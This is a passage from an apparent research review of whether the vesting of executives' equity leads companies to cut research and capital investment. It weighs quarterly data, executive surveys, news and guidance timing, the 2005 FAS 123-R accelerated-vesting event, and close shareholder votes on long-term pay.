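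When one standard deviation more equity vests, research spending at the median company is about $120,000 lower in that quarter, $190,000 lower in each of the next two quarters and $70,000 lower in the quarter after those. Adding up the separate quarterly estimates for research and net capital investment gives a rough total shortfall of $1.1 million over the four quarters. This is well below the headline $1.8 million, which assumes that spending stays down all year.

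The recovery fits the idea that executives postpone worthwhile projects, but there are other possible explanations. An executive who likes wasteful projects might return to them once the shares are sold. A seasonal pattern would also produce a fall followed by a recovery. If most of the projects do come back, the harm comes from delaying them by two or three quarters, and the study doesn't estimate that harm. A delay might barely hurt a retailer opening a new store, but a company racing a competitor to a patent could lose the whole project.

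### Which companies cut more

If executives cut good projects to impress investors, they should do it less where investors look beyond quarterly earnings. The researchers split the sample in half in several ways to test predictions of this kind. The table shows how much less research and net capital investment grew in a quarter for each extra $1 million of vesting equity, in dollars per $1 million of the company's assets. The figure for the whole sample is $224. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two halves.

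| Sample split by | Lower half | Upper half | Probability of the gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share owned by institutions | $437 | $69 | 2% |
| Share owned by holders of 1% or more | $367 | $27 | 3% |
| Number of holders of 1% or more | $465 | $24 | under 1% |
| Chief executive's age | $6 | $397 | 1% |
| Company size | $45 | $173 | 38% |
| Company age | $32 | $309 | 9% |

The ownership results are the clearest, with the effect of vesting close to zero where institutions and other large shareholders own more of the company. This supports the idea of myopia, because these shareholders have enough at stake to study a company closely and are less likely to be impressed by a brief rise in earnings. However, they could also prevent cuts by watching the board and complaining. If cuts are efficient, it is unclear what effect large shareholders should have, since they might either add to the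 pressure to remove waste or make it unnecessary.

Younger chief executives cut net capital investment much less than older ones. They have longer careers ahead, so they have more to lose if a cut damages the company and their reputation. If the cuts were removing waste, they should help a young executive's reputation. However, the age gap is not significant for capital expenditure, and it weakens after adjusting for company size.

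Younger and smaller companies usually have better opportunities to grow, so they should lose more by postponing a project. Their executives would therefore have reason to cut less, whether the usual cuts are myopic or efficient. If boards were timing vesting to avoid strong quarters, the link between vesting and investment cuts should instead be strongest at these companies, because they have the most to protect. The gap between old and young companies becomes much clearer once the researchers allow for size.

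The estimate for small companies, $45, is too imprecise to be reassuring. It is compatible with a fall of about $800 or a rise of about $700, so small companies could be cutting more than large ones. The researchers did find a significant link with company size in a different test, which used the whole sample instead of splitting it.

Edmans has become more cautious about what this evidence shows. In slides for a later talk, he called the comparisons between groups of companies indirect and wrote that the team had toned down its claims about myopia. The paper's title also changed, from *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* in the drafts to *Equity Vesting and Investment*. In *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, Edmans (2019) accepts that even when incentives clearly cause an action, it is difficult to show that the action reduces long-term value.

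The evidence that vesting affects investment is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The effect on investment still appears when researchers change the controls, the type of grant or the way of dating it. The main weakness of this evidence is that seasonal patterns could be responsible. The evidence of harm depends mostly on the recovery in spending and the differences between groups of companies, which fit myopia better than the other explanations but don't rule them out.

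### Later studies and other countries

Most follow-up research has used other designs instead of repeating the quarterly test on newer data. The closest parallel, Ladika and Sautner's *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* in the Review of Finance, found that US companies invested less after they removed the vesting periods on their chief executives' options.

Sun, in *Employee stock ownership plans and capital expenditures in China*, found a similar pattern for plans that give stock to employees more widely. Among listed Chinese companies from 2011 to 2021, these plans were associated with lower capital spending. The link was stronger when the plan had a shorter vesting period, when managers held more of the stock, when institutions owned less of the company and when the chief executive was older. The last two match the US results, which makes them less likely to be due to chance in one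 sample. But companies choose whether to set up a plan and how long its vesting period is. A company that expected to need less equipment might also prefer a short vesting period, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison of quarters at one company with a schedule fixed in advance.

British evidence concerns pay targets instead of vesting dates. *Executive Pay and Investment in the UK* (Forrest, Dance and colleagues, 2021), a study for the British government, examined FTSE All-Share companies from 2013 to 2019. Chief executives at these companies typically start to earn a bonus or a long-term award when a measure such as profit reaches a threshold, and earn no more once it passes a maximum. The researchers recalculated each measure as if investment had stayed at the previous year's level, to see whether the change in investment had affected the executive's pay.

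On that assumption, the executive would have missed the threshold in 158 cases. In 28 of them, or about 18%, investment fell by enough for the executive to reach it. In 284 cases the executive would have reached the maximum, and in 46 of these, or 16%, investment rose by enough to bring the result back below it. Once a bonus is close to its maximum, more profit earns the executive little or nothing this year and may lead the board to set a higher target next year, so it makes sense to spend the surplus on investment.

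These figures show that a change in investment can decide whether an executive gets paid, but they don't show why investment changed. Some companies would have cut spending in a bad year whatever the bonus rules were. In 94.5% of the 1,706 results that the researchers compared, the change in investment made no difference to whether the executive reached the target. Share buybacks had even less effect. London Business School's *Do CEOs' performance targets lead to short-termism* reports that the same team had earlier found that no FTSE 350 company successfully used buybacks to reach a bonus target between 2007 and 2017.

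Profit targets also give executives a different reason to cut investment than vesting dates do. An executive with vesting shares gains from a cut only if investors then pay more for the stock. If profit is just below a bonus threshold, the executive gains even when every investor knows about the cut, because the bonus depends on reported profit. The British results therefore can't confirm that executives cut investment to sell shares at a higher price.

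Other researchers have looked at patents, which come closer to measuring what research produces. Nguyen (2018), in *CEO Incentives and Corporate Innovation*, found that stronger incentives for chief executives were associated with more patents and more citations to them, but only in innovative industries and those with strong competition. Incentives from vested equity showed no such association. *Motivating high‐impact innovation* found that options, especially unvested ones, were associated with more innovation, as was generous severance pay for executives. The severance finding supports Laux's argument that fear of dismissal discourages long-term projects.

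Edmans and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant relationship between unvested equity and any of their five measures of investment growth. The results may be compatible, because a company can produce better patents without spending more. Their measure of unvested equity also combines shares that vest soon with shares that vest years later, and the two may have opposite effects.

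## Surveys and disclosure data on meeting short-term targets

Company records can show that investment grew less when equity vested, but not what executives were thinking. Surveys at least record what executives say they would give up to report better earnings. Company announcements and analysts' forecasts show what investors learned in the weeks when executives were selling shares.

### The 2003 survey of finance chiefs

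In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives in late 2003, most of them chief financial officers. They emailed the survey to 3,174 members of a professional organization and left paper forms at a New York conference. About 10% of those approached responded. The main results cover 312 listed companies, and the researchers also interviewed 20 senior executives.

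The survey's most famous result is that 78% of executives would give up some long-term value to make earnings vary less over time. Edmans and colleagues cite this as the share who would sacrifice value to meet earnings targets, but Graham and colleagues asked about targets separately. They asked executives which legal steps their company might take if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to miss its earnings target. About 80% agreed that it might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. Only 8% agreed that it might change its accounting assumptions.

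The 80% figure is limited evidence of myopia, because the question grouped research with advertising and maintenance and didn't mention any loss of value. A company can sometimes cancel an advertising campaign without much harm. Better evidence is that 55% agreed their company might delay a new project even if this meant a small sacrifice in value.

Graham and colleagues also asked the executives how likely their company was to approve a hypothetical project at four different levels of earnings. The project would return 16% at a company whose investors required 12%, so shareholders would want it, but it would reduce that quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share.

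| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average probability of approval | Executives certain of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 45% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 18% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 17% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 19% |

The average probability fell by 21 percentage points when approving the project meant missing the forecast. In the last row, the company will miss by 50 cents whatever it does, so rejecting the project wouldn't help it meet the target. Graham and colleagues expected more executives to approve the project in that case, but slightly fewer did. Perhaps executives think that each extra cent of shortfall lowers the share price further, as it would in Stein's model. They may also become more cautious about new spending in a bad quarter.

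### Why executives want to meet targets

About 82% of the executives agreed that meeting earnings targets helps maintain or raise the share price, and 77% that it helps the management team's reputation, but only 40% that it helps employees earn bonuses. One executive told the interviewers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

Several interviewees said investors expect any well-run company to be able to find a few extra cents of earnings, so missing by a cent or two suggests that something is badly wrong. In Stein's model, managers keep borrowing from future earnings for much the same reason. Most executives thought sacrificing some value was the right decision, given how sharply share prices can fall after a miss.

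Companies without a listed share price also face pressure to meet targets. Of the small group of private companies in the survey, 86% said they might cut discretionary spending to meet a target, not significantly different from the 80% of listed companies. The private companies cared much less about the share price, but about 70% wanted to avoid breaking loan conditions and 63% wanted employees to earn their bonuses.

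Technology companies were more willing than others to make cuts. About 90% said they might cut discretionary spending, compared with 79% of other companies, and 72% said they might delay a valuable project, compared with 53%. Unprofitable companies were also more willing to delay projects than profitable ones. These results are some evidence against the idea that investors in young technology companies ignore current earnings. However, only about 40 technology companies took part, and some were probably mature businesses with steady profits.

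### What the answers can't show

Executives who say their company might cut research won't necessarily cut it. They may have misunderstood the questions or repeated what they learned at business school, and the 90% who didn't respond may have had different views. Graham and colleagues suspect the true figures are higher, because people don't like admitting they would destroy value.

The survey took place soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when executives had new legal duties to certify their accounts. Executives probably found it much easier to admit to cutting research than to adjusting their accounts, so the 8% figure is less believable than the 80% figure.

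*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) goes further and concludes that companies lose more value by trying to hit earnings targets than investors lost in the famous frauds of the time. It uses the same survey, so it isn't independent evidence. The survey asked executives what they would do, which is a weak basis for estimating how much value companies have actually lost.

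The survey's main limitation as evidence about vesting is that its questions about earnings targets didn't mention vesting dates or the executives' own share sales. Most respondents were also finance chiefs rather than chief executives. The survey makes it more plausible that executives would cut research to raise earnings, but it can't show that they do so more when their equity vests.

### Forecasts and guidance in vesting quarters

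A company reports its earnings after the quarter ends, so if an executive cuts research in May and sells shares in June, investors won't see the higher profit until July or later. The cut raises the sale price only if investors hear about the improvement before the sale.

Edmans and colleagues looked at how analysts' earnings forecasts changed during the quarter at companies with at least five analysts. Analysts raised their forecasts more when more of the chief executive's equity was vesting. The result also held when the researchers counted only changes made before the executive's last share sale of the quarter, so investors heard better news before the executive finished selling.

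The revisions were small. An extra $2.3 million of vesting equity, which is one standard deviation, was associated with forecast earnings about a quarter of a cent higher on a $30 share. For the median company in the full sample, with a market value of about $840 million, that is about $76,000 of profit. The same company would spend about $119,000 less on research in a quarter with that much more vesting equity, adding about $77,000 to profit after tax at the 35% federal rate of the time. The two figures match so closely partly by luck, because companies with five analysts are larger than the median. But the forecasts rose by about as much as they should have if analysts had learned of the savings.

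Edmans and colleagues argue that this counts against the idea that boards schedule vesting for quarters with few good projects. If boards could foresee such a quarter years ahead, analysts should have known about it by the time it began and would have had no reason to raise their forecasts during it. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since boards know more about a company's plans than analysts do.

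The researchers also looked at earnings guidance, which is one way analysts could learn of the savings. They counted guidance as positive if the company expected to beat or match analysts' forecasts, or reported better sales. One standard deviation more vesting equity was associated with 0.04 more positive announcements per quarter, or one extra announcement in every 25 such quarters, compared with an average quarterly change of 0.07. Negative guidance didn't change significantly, so these companies weren't simply giving investors more news of every kind. The increase in positive guidance is significant only at the 10% level, which makes it weaker evidence than the change in forecasts.

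### Beating forecasts by a cent

Raising analysts' expectations is risky because the company may then miss them. An executive who wants to sell at a high price would ideally raise forecasts to a cent below what the company will actually earn. Many of the finance chiefs in the 2003 interviews were more cautious and guided analysts to a number below their internal target.

Edmans and colleagues found that companies with more vesting equity were more likely to match the forecast or beat it by up to one cent, but not significantly more likely to beat it by a larger margin. They concluded that executives were releasing just enough good news to meet the forecast.

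This is probably the weakest of their disclosure results. The estimate for narrow beats is significant only at the 10% level, and the estimate for larger beats is nearly the same size before the researchers convert it into probabilities. In the study's text, the increase in narrow beats is 4 percentage points, compared with a normal rate of 11.1%, but the published estimates imply only about 0.3 points. The test also compares companies with others in the same broad industry, whereas the investment test compares each company with itself. Companies that grant a lot of equity may be better at beating forecasts for other reasons.

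The same estimates more clearly support the simpler claim that companies with more vesting equity meet or beat forecasts more often overall. The increase is about 1.3 percentage points, significant at the 1% level, although the estimate relies on the same comparison between companies.

### When executives sold

Positive guidance helps an executive only if they can sell stock soon afterward. The table covers vesting quarters in which the company issued positive guidance and the chief executive sold stock. It compares the percentage of those sales made soon after the guidance with the percentage expected if the executive had sold evenly over the quarter.

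| Trading days after positive guidance | Actual share of sales | Share if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 11.5% | 6.2% |
| Up to 5 | 24.7% | 12.3% |
| Up to 10 | 39.6% | 22.6% |
| Up to 15 | 55.6% | 32.9% |
| Up to 20 | 67.0% | 43.2% |

Executives sold more after good news, but they may not have chosen the timing. About 80% of guidance came out with the previous quarter's earnings, and many companies allow executives to trade only in the days after an earnings announcement, so sales would cluster after guidance of any kind. Comparing these figures with sales after negative guidance would help show whether executives deliberately waited for good news before selling.

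Edmans and colleagues point out that an executive benefits from the higher price either way. This gives the executive a reason to want good guidance, but it doesn't show that anyone issued guidance for that purpose.

### Is $24,000 enough to matter?

Share prices rose an average of 2.5% more than the market in the three days around positive guidance. Chief executives sold an average of $958,414 of stock within 20 trading days of the guidance. Multiplying the two gives a gain of $23,960, less than 4% of the average chief executive's salary in the sample, which seems a small reward for interfering with a company's investment plans.

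Edmans and colleagues reply that wealthy people respond to smaller sums than this. They cite research in which fees averaging $1,000 affected whether directors attended board meetings. In another study, executives gained a median of about $16,500, in 2008 dollars, within 20 trading days of receiving well-timed option grants. Later research found that companies had achieved this timing by illegally backdating the grants. In a study of illegal insider trading in the 1980s, the median gain was about $35,000 per stock, also in 2008 dollars. Cutting research is legal, so an executive should need less money to find it worthwhile.

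These comparisons show that small gains can tempt some people, but those who break the law for $35,000 may not be typical. A more useful comparison is between the gain and what the executive would lose from a cut. Suppose a company worth $840 million postpones $445,000 of investment, the quarterly shortfall estimated for the median company, and loses a tenth of that amount because of the delay. The loss of $44,500 is about 0.005% of the company's value. An executive who keeps $19 million of its stock, roughly the average unvested holding plus the median vested one, loses about $1,000.

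The conclusion holds even if the assumed tenth is far too low. The executive would lose more than $24,000 only if the company lost more than about $1.1 million, which exceeds the whole amount it postponed. Other shareholders bear most of the loss, so even a modest gain can be worthwhile for the executive.

However, the executive gains the full $24,000 only if the cut leads to positive guidance that the company wouldn't otherwise have issued. In the data, one standard deviation more vesting equity appears to produce only 0.04 extra announcements. The average gain from extra guidance is therefore about $960 a quarter, roughly the same as the loss in the example. This makes the money a plausible motive mainly for executives who plan a large sale and whose company's earnings are close to the level that would justify positive guidance.

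The estimate also leaves out anything the executive gains by other means, such as interviews and press releases, as well as reputation, which the finance chiefs in the 2003 survey considered more important than bonuses.

### Good news in vesting months

An executive can also raise the share price without changing the research budget, by choosing when to announce good news. *Strategic news releases in equity vesting months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) tested whether chief executives do this. The study used vesting schedules to predict the months in which each chief executive would sell shares. It then counted the company's news releases in those months, separating discretionary news, which the company can time as it likes, from the rest.

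Companies released 20% more discretionary news in months when the chief executive was likely to sell newly vested shares. The increase came entirely from positive news. Companies also released less news in the month before and the month after, which suggests they moved announcements into the vesting month rather than finding more to announce.

In a 2014 draft, Edmans and colleagues had found a smaller difference, with companies releasing 5% more discretionary news in vesting months than in the months before. In both versions, they found that the news temporarily raised the share price and made the shares easier to trade. In the draft, they also found that chief executives sold shares shortly after the news releases.

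News that the company couldn't time didn't increase in vesting months, though it should have if these were just busy months for the company. As in the investment study, a seasonal pattern is harder to rule out, because a company might launch products in the same month that it grants equity.

The news study fits the theory of myopia better than the guidance results do, because the rise in the share price was temporary. But announcing a new product three weeks early or late probably costs the company little. The most likely losers are investors who buy at the inflated price, including anyone who buys the executive's shares. An executive who would reschedule a press release to suit a vesting date might still refuse to cancel a research project.

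## Natural experiments that changed vesting periods or the horizon of pay

The quarterly records can't fully rule out that equity happens to vest in quarters when companies would have invested less anyway. A better test needs a change in when executives' equity vests that is unrelated to the company's plans. In 2005 an accounting rule led hundreds of US companies to let their executives' options vest early. Researchers have also compared companies where shareholders narrowly approved longer-term pay with those where they narrowly rejected it, since the result of a very close vote is largely luck.

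### Why hundreds of companies let options vest early

For decades, most US companies granted stock options without recording any cost. The rules required them to record an expense only if the option let its holder buy shares below the market price on the day of the grant, and companies usually set the option's purchase price equal to that market price. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, tried to change this in 1993. More than 4,000 Silicon Valley employees rallied against the proposal and the Senate passed a resolution opposing it, according to a 2014 draft of Ladika and Sautner's Review of Finance paper. FASB settled for having companies disclose the cost in a footnote to their accounts.

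After the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, FASB tried again. In December 2004 it issued FAS 123-R, which required companies to estimate the value of the options they granted and subtract it from earnings. The standard also covered unvested options granted earlier, according to *Accelerated Vesting of Stock Options in Anticipation of FAS 123-R*.

Companies could avoid most or all of the charge on old options by making them vest before the standard took effect. FASB voted four to three in October 2004 to allow this, according to a draft of *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2015).

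Suppose a company has a million unvested options with an exercise price of $20, and under the new standard it would have to record a $6 expense for each. If it does nothing, its reported profit falls by a total of $6 million over the next few years. If the shares trade at $18, it can vest the options immediately and record no expense. If they trade at $22, vesting the options immediately means recording the $2 difference on each, which is still $4 million less than if it did nothing.

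*Do top executives behave myopically?* (Sautner, 2016) put the average saving from accelerating option vesting at 23% of net income. The hospital operator HCA avoided an $83 million fall in net income this way, and its spokesperson said "the whole idea behind the move was absolutely to not recognize an expense."

Ladika and Sautner count 723 companies that made options vest early. The companies did this for employees at every level, but the change was especially large for chief executives. Afterward, a given rise in the share price added 78% less to the value of chief executives' unvested equity, the largest drop at these companies in ten years.

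### Two deadlines

Companies that made options vest early may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected investment. Ladika and Sautner therefore used differences in when companies had to comply with FAS 123-R. In April 2005, two months before the rule was due to take effect, the SEC postponed it to the start of each company's first fiscal year beginning after June 15. A company whose fiscal year ended on June 30 had to comply in July 2005, while one whose year ended on May 31 had until June 2006. Most companies had chosen their fiscal years long before, so their compliance dates were largely accidental.

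The 2014 draft of the Review of Finance paper covers 5,373 companies listed in New York or on Nasdaq. In 2005, 10.7% of companies with fiscal years ending between June and December made options vest early, compared with 6% of those with years ending between January and May. On average, the June-to-December group accelerated 2.5 percentage points more of its outstanding options. The average for the whole sample was 3.3%. This first-stage result comfortably passes the usual statistical test of whether a predictor is strong enough to use.

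The researchers used the fiscal year-end to predict how many options each company would accelerate, then tested whether companies with higher predictions invested less. In effect, they compared late companies with early ones, whether or not each company had accelerated options. The two groups had invested similar amounts before the standard. The researchers controlled for some differences between them in debt, profitability and a few other respects.

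The published version also uses the second deadline. If early vesting leads to cuts, investment should fall at late companies in 2005 and at early companies in 2006.

### How much investment fell

Ladika and Sautner found that early vesting led chief executives to cut capital expenditure and research. The cuts came to $14 million at the median company that accelerated vesting. Sautner, in *What Do Financial Economists Know About Short Termism?*, reports that the investment rate fell by 5.2 percentage points, about a quarter of its standard deviation, when a company accelerated one standard deviation more of its options.

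The 2014 draft gives separate estimates for different types of spending, each measured against the industry average. The dollar figures in the table are for a company with $499 million in assets, the median in the draft among companies that accelerated vesting.

| Type of spending | Fall, % of assets | Fall, dollars | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 0.6% | $3.0 million | Yes |
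| Advertising | 0.7% | $3.5 million | Yes, at 5% |
| Research and development | 1.1% | $5.5 million | No |
| Capital expenditure plus research | 1.7% | $8.5 million | Yes, at 5% |

The estimate for research is the largest for any single type of spending but also the least certain, partly because many companies don't report what they spend on research. The draft also reports no increase in spending on rented equipment, so companies weren't simply leasing what they would otherwise have bought.

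The cut is much larger in the published version than in the draft, and the fall in research is part of the published version's main finding. Between versions, the researchers changed their main measure and how they used the two deadlines, so some difference is unsurprising. But the difference suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on how they estimate it.

The results fit the theory of myopia well. Companies that accelerated vesting went on to report higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a while. Over the following year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received. Chief executives whose horizons shortened more also cut investment more.

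In the draft, capital expenditure fell only at companies with little competition or few analysts following them. The researchers had expected this, because a cut may hurt a company in a competitive market before the executive can sell, and analysts may notice the damage. The result for analysts resembles the quarterly finding that vesting had little effect where large shareholders were watching. Having more independent directors made no detectable difference.

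A rise in the share price after a cut in investment needn't mean that investors were fooled. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) treats cuts after a fall in the share price as a costly way for managers to influence whether investors see the bad news as temporary. This is relevant because companies whose shares had done badly were more likely to accelerate vesting. An executive with newly vested options would still have more reason to cut, but the higher share price might be accurate.

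### Did early vesting cause the cuts?

The draft showed no difference in investment between companies that accelerated vesting and companies that didn't. The cuts appeared only when the researchers used fiscal years to predict acceleration. They attribute this to growing companies both granting more options and investing more, which would hide the effect in a simple comparison. That is plausible, but it means the evidence depends entirely on the comparison between late and early companies.

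That comparison magnifies small errors. Suppose each group has 1,000 companies, and 107 in the late group and 60 in the early group accelerate. If the late group invests 0.1% of assets less for some unrelated reason, the method attributes the whole difference to the 47 extra companies that accelerated, as if each had cut investment by 2.1% of its assets.

A lasting difference between the groups can't explain the result. The same test on investment in 2002 and 2003, before anyone could have known the details of the standard, showed no effect. The result also held among only the companies with fiscal years ending between March and August, a more similar group.

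Something that affected late companies only in 2005 is harder to rule out. The groups' annual figures cover different months, since a company whose fiscal year ended in March 2005 had done most of that year's spending in 2004. Subtracting the industry average for the same fiscal year should remove much of this problem. Using the second deadline also helps, because a coincidence would have to affect late companies in one year and early companies in the next. However, according to the 2014 draft, 2006 was a poor test because executives at late companies might still have been cutting investment.

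FAS 123-R could also have affected investment without any change in vesting. *Limited Attention to Detail in Financial Markets* (Cronqvist, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) found that analysts and investors valued companies less after option expenses reduced reported earnings, although underlying profitability hadn't changed. An executive who foresaw this might have cut spending to offset the expense. Late companies faced the expense sooner, so in the comparison those cuts would look like an effect of early vesting.

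The timing is partial evidence against this explanation, because companies cut investment in the year they accelerated vesting and began recording the expense only the following year. But an executive might prepare for a bad year by, for example, buying less equipment in 2005 to reduce depreciation in 2006.

The timing is also a small problem for the vesting explanation. If a company made its options vest in December 2005, its executives would have cut that year's investment because of it only if they had expected the vesting months earlier. The draft argues that they could have expected it, since FASB had announced the exemption in October 2004.

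Even if the method works perfectly, it measures the effect only at companies whose decision on whether to accelerate vesting depended on their deadline. The estimate excludes companies whose boards would never have accelerated vesting, perhaps because they feared what executives would do. Executives at those companies might respond more strongly or not at all.

### Executives who left

Early vesting also meant that executives would forfeit fewer options if they resigned. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) used the same event and two deadlines to study departures. Acceleration brought chief executives' vesting dates forward by 19 months on average. A chief executive who left could keep an extra $800,000 of options, about a year's worth of their equity pay.

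When a company accelerated the vesting of one standard deviation more of its options, the voluntary departure rate of chief executives rose from 5% to 21.2%. Turnover among a wider group of top executives rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. The increase was larger for chief executives who would otherwise have waited longer for their options to vest.

In the 2015 draft, Jochem and colleagues found that executive departures rose first at late companies. A year later, departures fell back at those companies and jumped at early ones. Outside directors, who held little unvested equity, didn't leave more often. This pattern is persuasive because it is hard to think of an unrelated event that would have affected executives but not directors, and would have reached the two groups of companies a year apart.

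Accelerating companies lost 1.5% of their market value, or $29 million on average, in the three days around the announcement that a chief executive was leaving. They took 106 days longer to find a permanent replacement than other companies that lost a chief executive. They later paid new chief executives 32% more, and remaining executives 11% more, than accelerating companies that had lost nobody.

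Boards may still have had good reasons to accelerate vesting. The 2015 draft estimates the expected loss from departures at $5 million per company, while missing analysts' forecasts could have cost more than $20 million. Boards may also have underestimated how many executives would leave, since they didn't immediately grant new equity to replace what had vested.

The departures make it harder to explain the cut in investment. An executive may cut a long-term project because they plan to sell their shares before the damage appears, or because they plan to be working elsewhere by then. According to Ladika and Sautner, the typical chief executive who left was in their mid-50s, and many went on to serve on boards or work in private equity. Early vesting made it easier both to sell and to leave, so we can't tell from this event how much each motive contributed to the cut.

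The 2014 draft mentions 42 companies that let options vest early but barred employees from selling the shares until the original vesting date. Executives there could leave without losing their options but couldn't sell any sooner. If investment had fallen at these companies too, the freedom to leave would be the more likely cause. The researchers dropped these companies from the sample, and 42 is probably too few for a reliable test.

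Laux's model, in which executives fear losing unvested options if dismissed, predicts that investment would rise, but it fell. This suggests that at these companies the temptation to sell or leave was stronger than any relief from the fear of dismissal. However, Laux wanted executives to wait before exercising their options, and most of these companies did not require this.

Ordinary employees' options vested too, and this may have affected research budgets directly. *The Option to Quit* (2018) found that staff turnover falls while broad grants of options are vesting and later rises by about as much. *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) found that employees with options were 88% to 239% more likely to quit shortly after a vesting date. If researchers left in 2005 and companies were slow to replace them, research spending would have fallen without any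 executive deciding to cut it, though that wouldn't easily explain the fall in advertising.

### Close votes on long-term pay

*Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) studied attempts to lengthen executives' horizons, whereas FAS 123-R led companies to shorten them. Between 1997 and 2012, shareholders of large US companies voted on 808 proposals for more long-term executive pay. The proposals favored stock that executives couldn't sell soon, options they couldn't exercise soon, or plans that rewarded them for meeting goals over several years.

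Companies whose shareholders approve such a proposal by a wide margin may differ from those whose shareholders reject it, but a very close vote could easily have gone the other way. In February 2005, for example, shareholders of the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies approved a proposal with 50.1% of the vote. Flammer and Bansal compared companies where proposals narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. They found no significant differences between the two groups before the votes, and no sign that anyone had manipulated the results.

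The table shows how much better a company's shares performed on the day of the vote, after adjusting for market movements, if the proposal passed than if it failed. The last row uses every vote, fits a separate curve on each side of the passing threshold, and measures the gap between the curves at the threshold.

| Votes included | Number of votes | Extra return if passed | Probability of the gap by chance |
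|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of the line | 152 | 0.68% | 10% |
| Within 5 points | 65 | 1.42% | 3% |
| Within 2.5 points | 19 | 2.28% | 9% |
| All, with fitted curves | 808 | 1.14% | under 1% |

The headline estimate of 1.14% would be worth about $160 million at the median company in the sample. It is the most precise estimate, but only because it fits the curves partly to hundreds of votes that weren't close. The estimates from close votes alone have the same sign but are much less precise.

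Two to four years after the vote, companies that narrowly passed a proposal also had an annual return on assets 0.9 percentage points higher, and a profit margin 1.9 points higher, than they would otherwise have had. Sales growth was 3.9 points higher, though this estimate just misses significance at the 5% level. Flammer and Bansal emphasize that results dipped in the year of the vote, as they would if companies were paying for projects with distant benefits, but the dip is too small to distinguish from chance.

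Research spending rose by 0.4% to 0.5% of assets, roughly a tenth of what companies in the sample normally spent. Two to four years after the vote, companies were filing about 3% more patents, and other inventors cited each patent slightly more often. More of the patents were either highly cited or hardly cited at all, which suggests that companies were taking more risks. The patent data end in 2006, so they provide little evidence about the later votes. Companies' ratings for their treatment of employees and the environment also improved.

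Chief executives were not noticeably more likely to leave after a proposal passed, so the changes seem to come from executives who stayed and behaved differently. This is an advantage over the accounting event.

### What a close vote can't show

These votes weren't binding, and Flammer and Bansal didn't observe which boards followed them. Long-term pay rose after proposals passed, so at least some boards probably acted on the votes. Flammer and Bansal argue that this uncertainty can only lead them to underestimate the effect, since some companies that passed a proposal will have ignored it.

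This makes it harder to believe that pay alone caused the rise in share prices. If passing a proposal raised the chance of the board adopting it by 50 percentage points, adoption would have to be worth about 2.3% of the company's value, or $320 million at the median company. Investors may instead have taken the vote as a sign that the board would have to listen to shareholders on other matters too.

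The proposals could have changed how much equity executives received as well as how long they had to wait for it, and the votes can't separate the two effects. By the study's measure, the median chief executive had received no long-term pay in the year before the vote. Giving such an executive $2 million of restricted stock strengthens the overall incentive to raise the share price, whereas extending an existing vesting period from three years to five mainly changes the horizon.

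Flammer and Bansal also caution that the results may not apply to companies without activist shareholders. The companies in their sample had more than seven times the assets of other listed companies. The higher research spending and the later profits both followed the same vote, so the results do not show that the spending caused the profits.

### How the estimates compare with the quarterly records

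| Evidence | Change in incentives | Effect on yearly spending, % of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly vesting, 2007–10 | $2.3 million more equity vesting in a quarter | Research and net capital investment 0.2% lower |
| Early vesting under FAS 123-R | One standard deviation more options vesting early | Research and capital expenditure about 5% lower |
| Close votes, 1997–2012 | Shareholders narrowly approve long-term pay | Research 0.4% to 0.5% higher |

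All three kinds of evidence link shorter horizons with lower investment, but the published estimate for FAS 123-R is about 25 times the yearly figure from the quarterly records. The difference is easy to miss because the quarterly study reports a fall of 0.052% of assets, while Sautner's slides report a fall of 0.052, or 5.2%.

Some of the gap makes sense, because an ordinary vesting date leaves most of an executive's equity locked up. In the earlier example, an executive selling $1 million of stock and keeping $7 million would accept a lasting fall of up to a seventh of the temporary rise. If the $7 million was all unvested and 78% of it suddenly vested, they could sell about $6.5 million and would have about $1.5 million locked up. If they sold all $6.5 million, they would accept a lasting fall more than four times as large as the temporary rise.

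The estimates for FAS 123-R look too large. In the 2014 draft, the $3 million cut in capital expenditure corresponds to an extra 2% of a company's options vesting early. The average company that accelerated vesting in 2005 did so for 26.5% of its options. If the effect grew in proportion to the share of options accelerated, that company would have cut capital expenditure by an amount equal to about 7.5% of its assets. The average company in Flammer and Bansal's sample spent 4.6% of its assets on capital expenditure in a year. Either the effect levels off quickly, or the comparison between late and early companies also reflects differences other than vesting.

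The direction of the effect is more secure, because the designs have different weaknesses. Seasonal patterns could distort the quarterly records, but not a comparison of yearly investment before and after a new accounting standard. The standard might have affected companies in other ways, but it already applied to all of them by 2007, when the quarterly data begin. Close votes avoid both problems and leave boards little room to choose the timing, although they test a broader change in pay. Publication bias could affect all of these studies, because journals may be more willing to publish research that finds an effect. Sautner lists this as a caveat to research on short-termism.

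The quarterly estimates are probably the better guide to how much spending might change at a company whose equity vests in regular instalments. The events of 2005 are more relevant when executives can suddenly sell most of their equity.

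## Whether actions taken at vesting harm the company later

Companies increase investment more slowly when their chief executives' equity vests. Outsiders can see how much a company spends, but not the quality of the projects it drops. Spending later recovers, but outsiders can't tell from the recovery how much the delay harmed the company.

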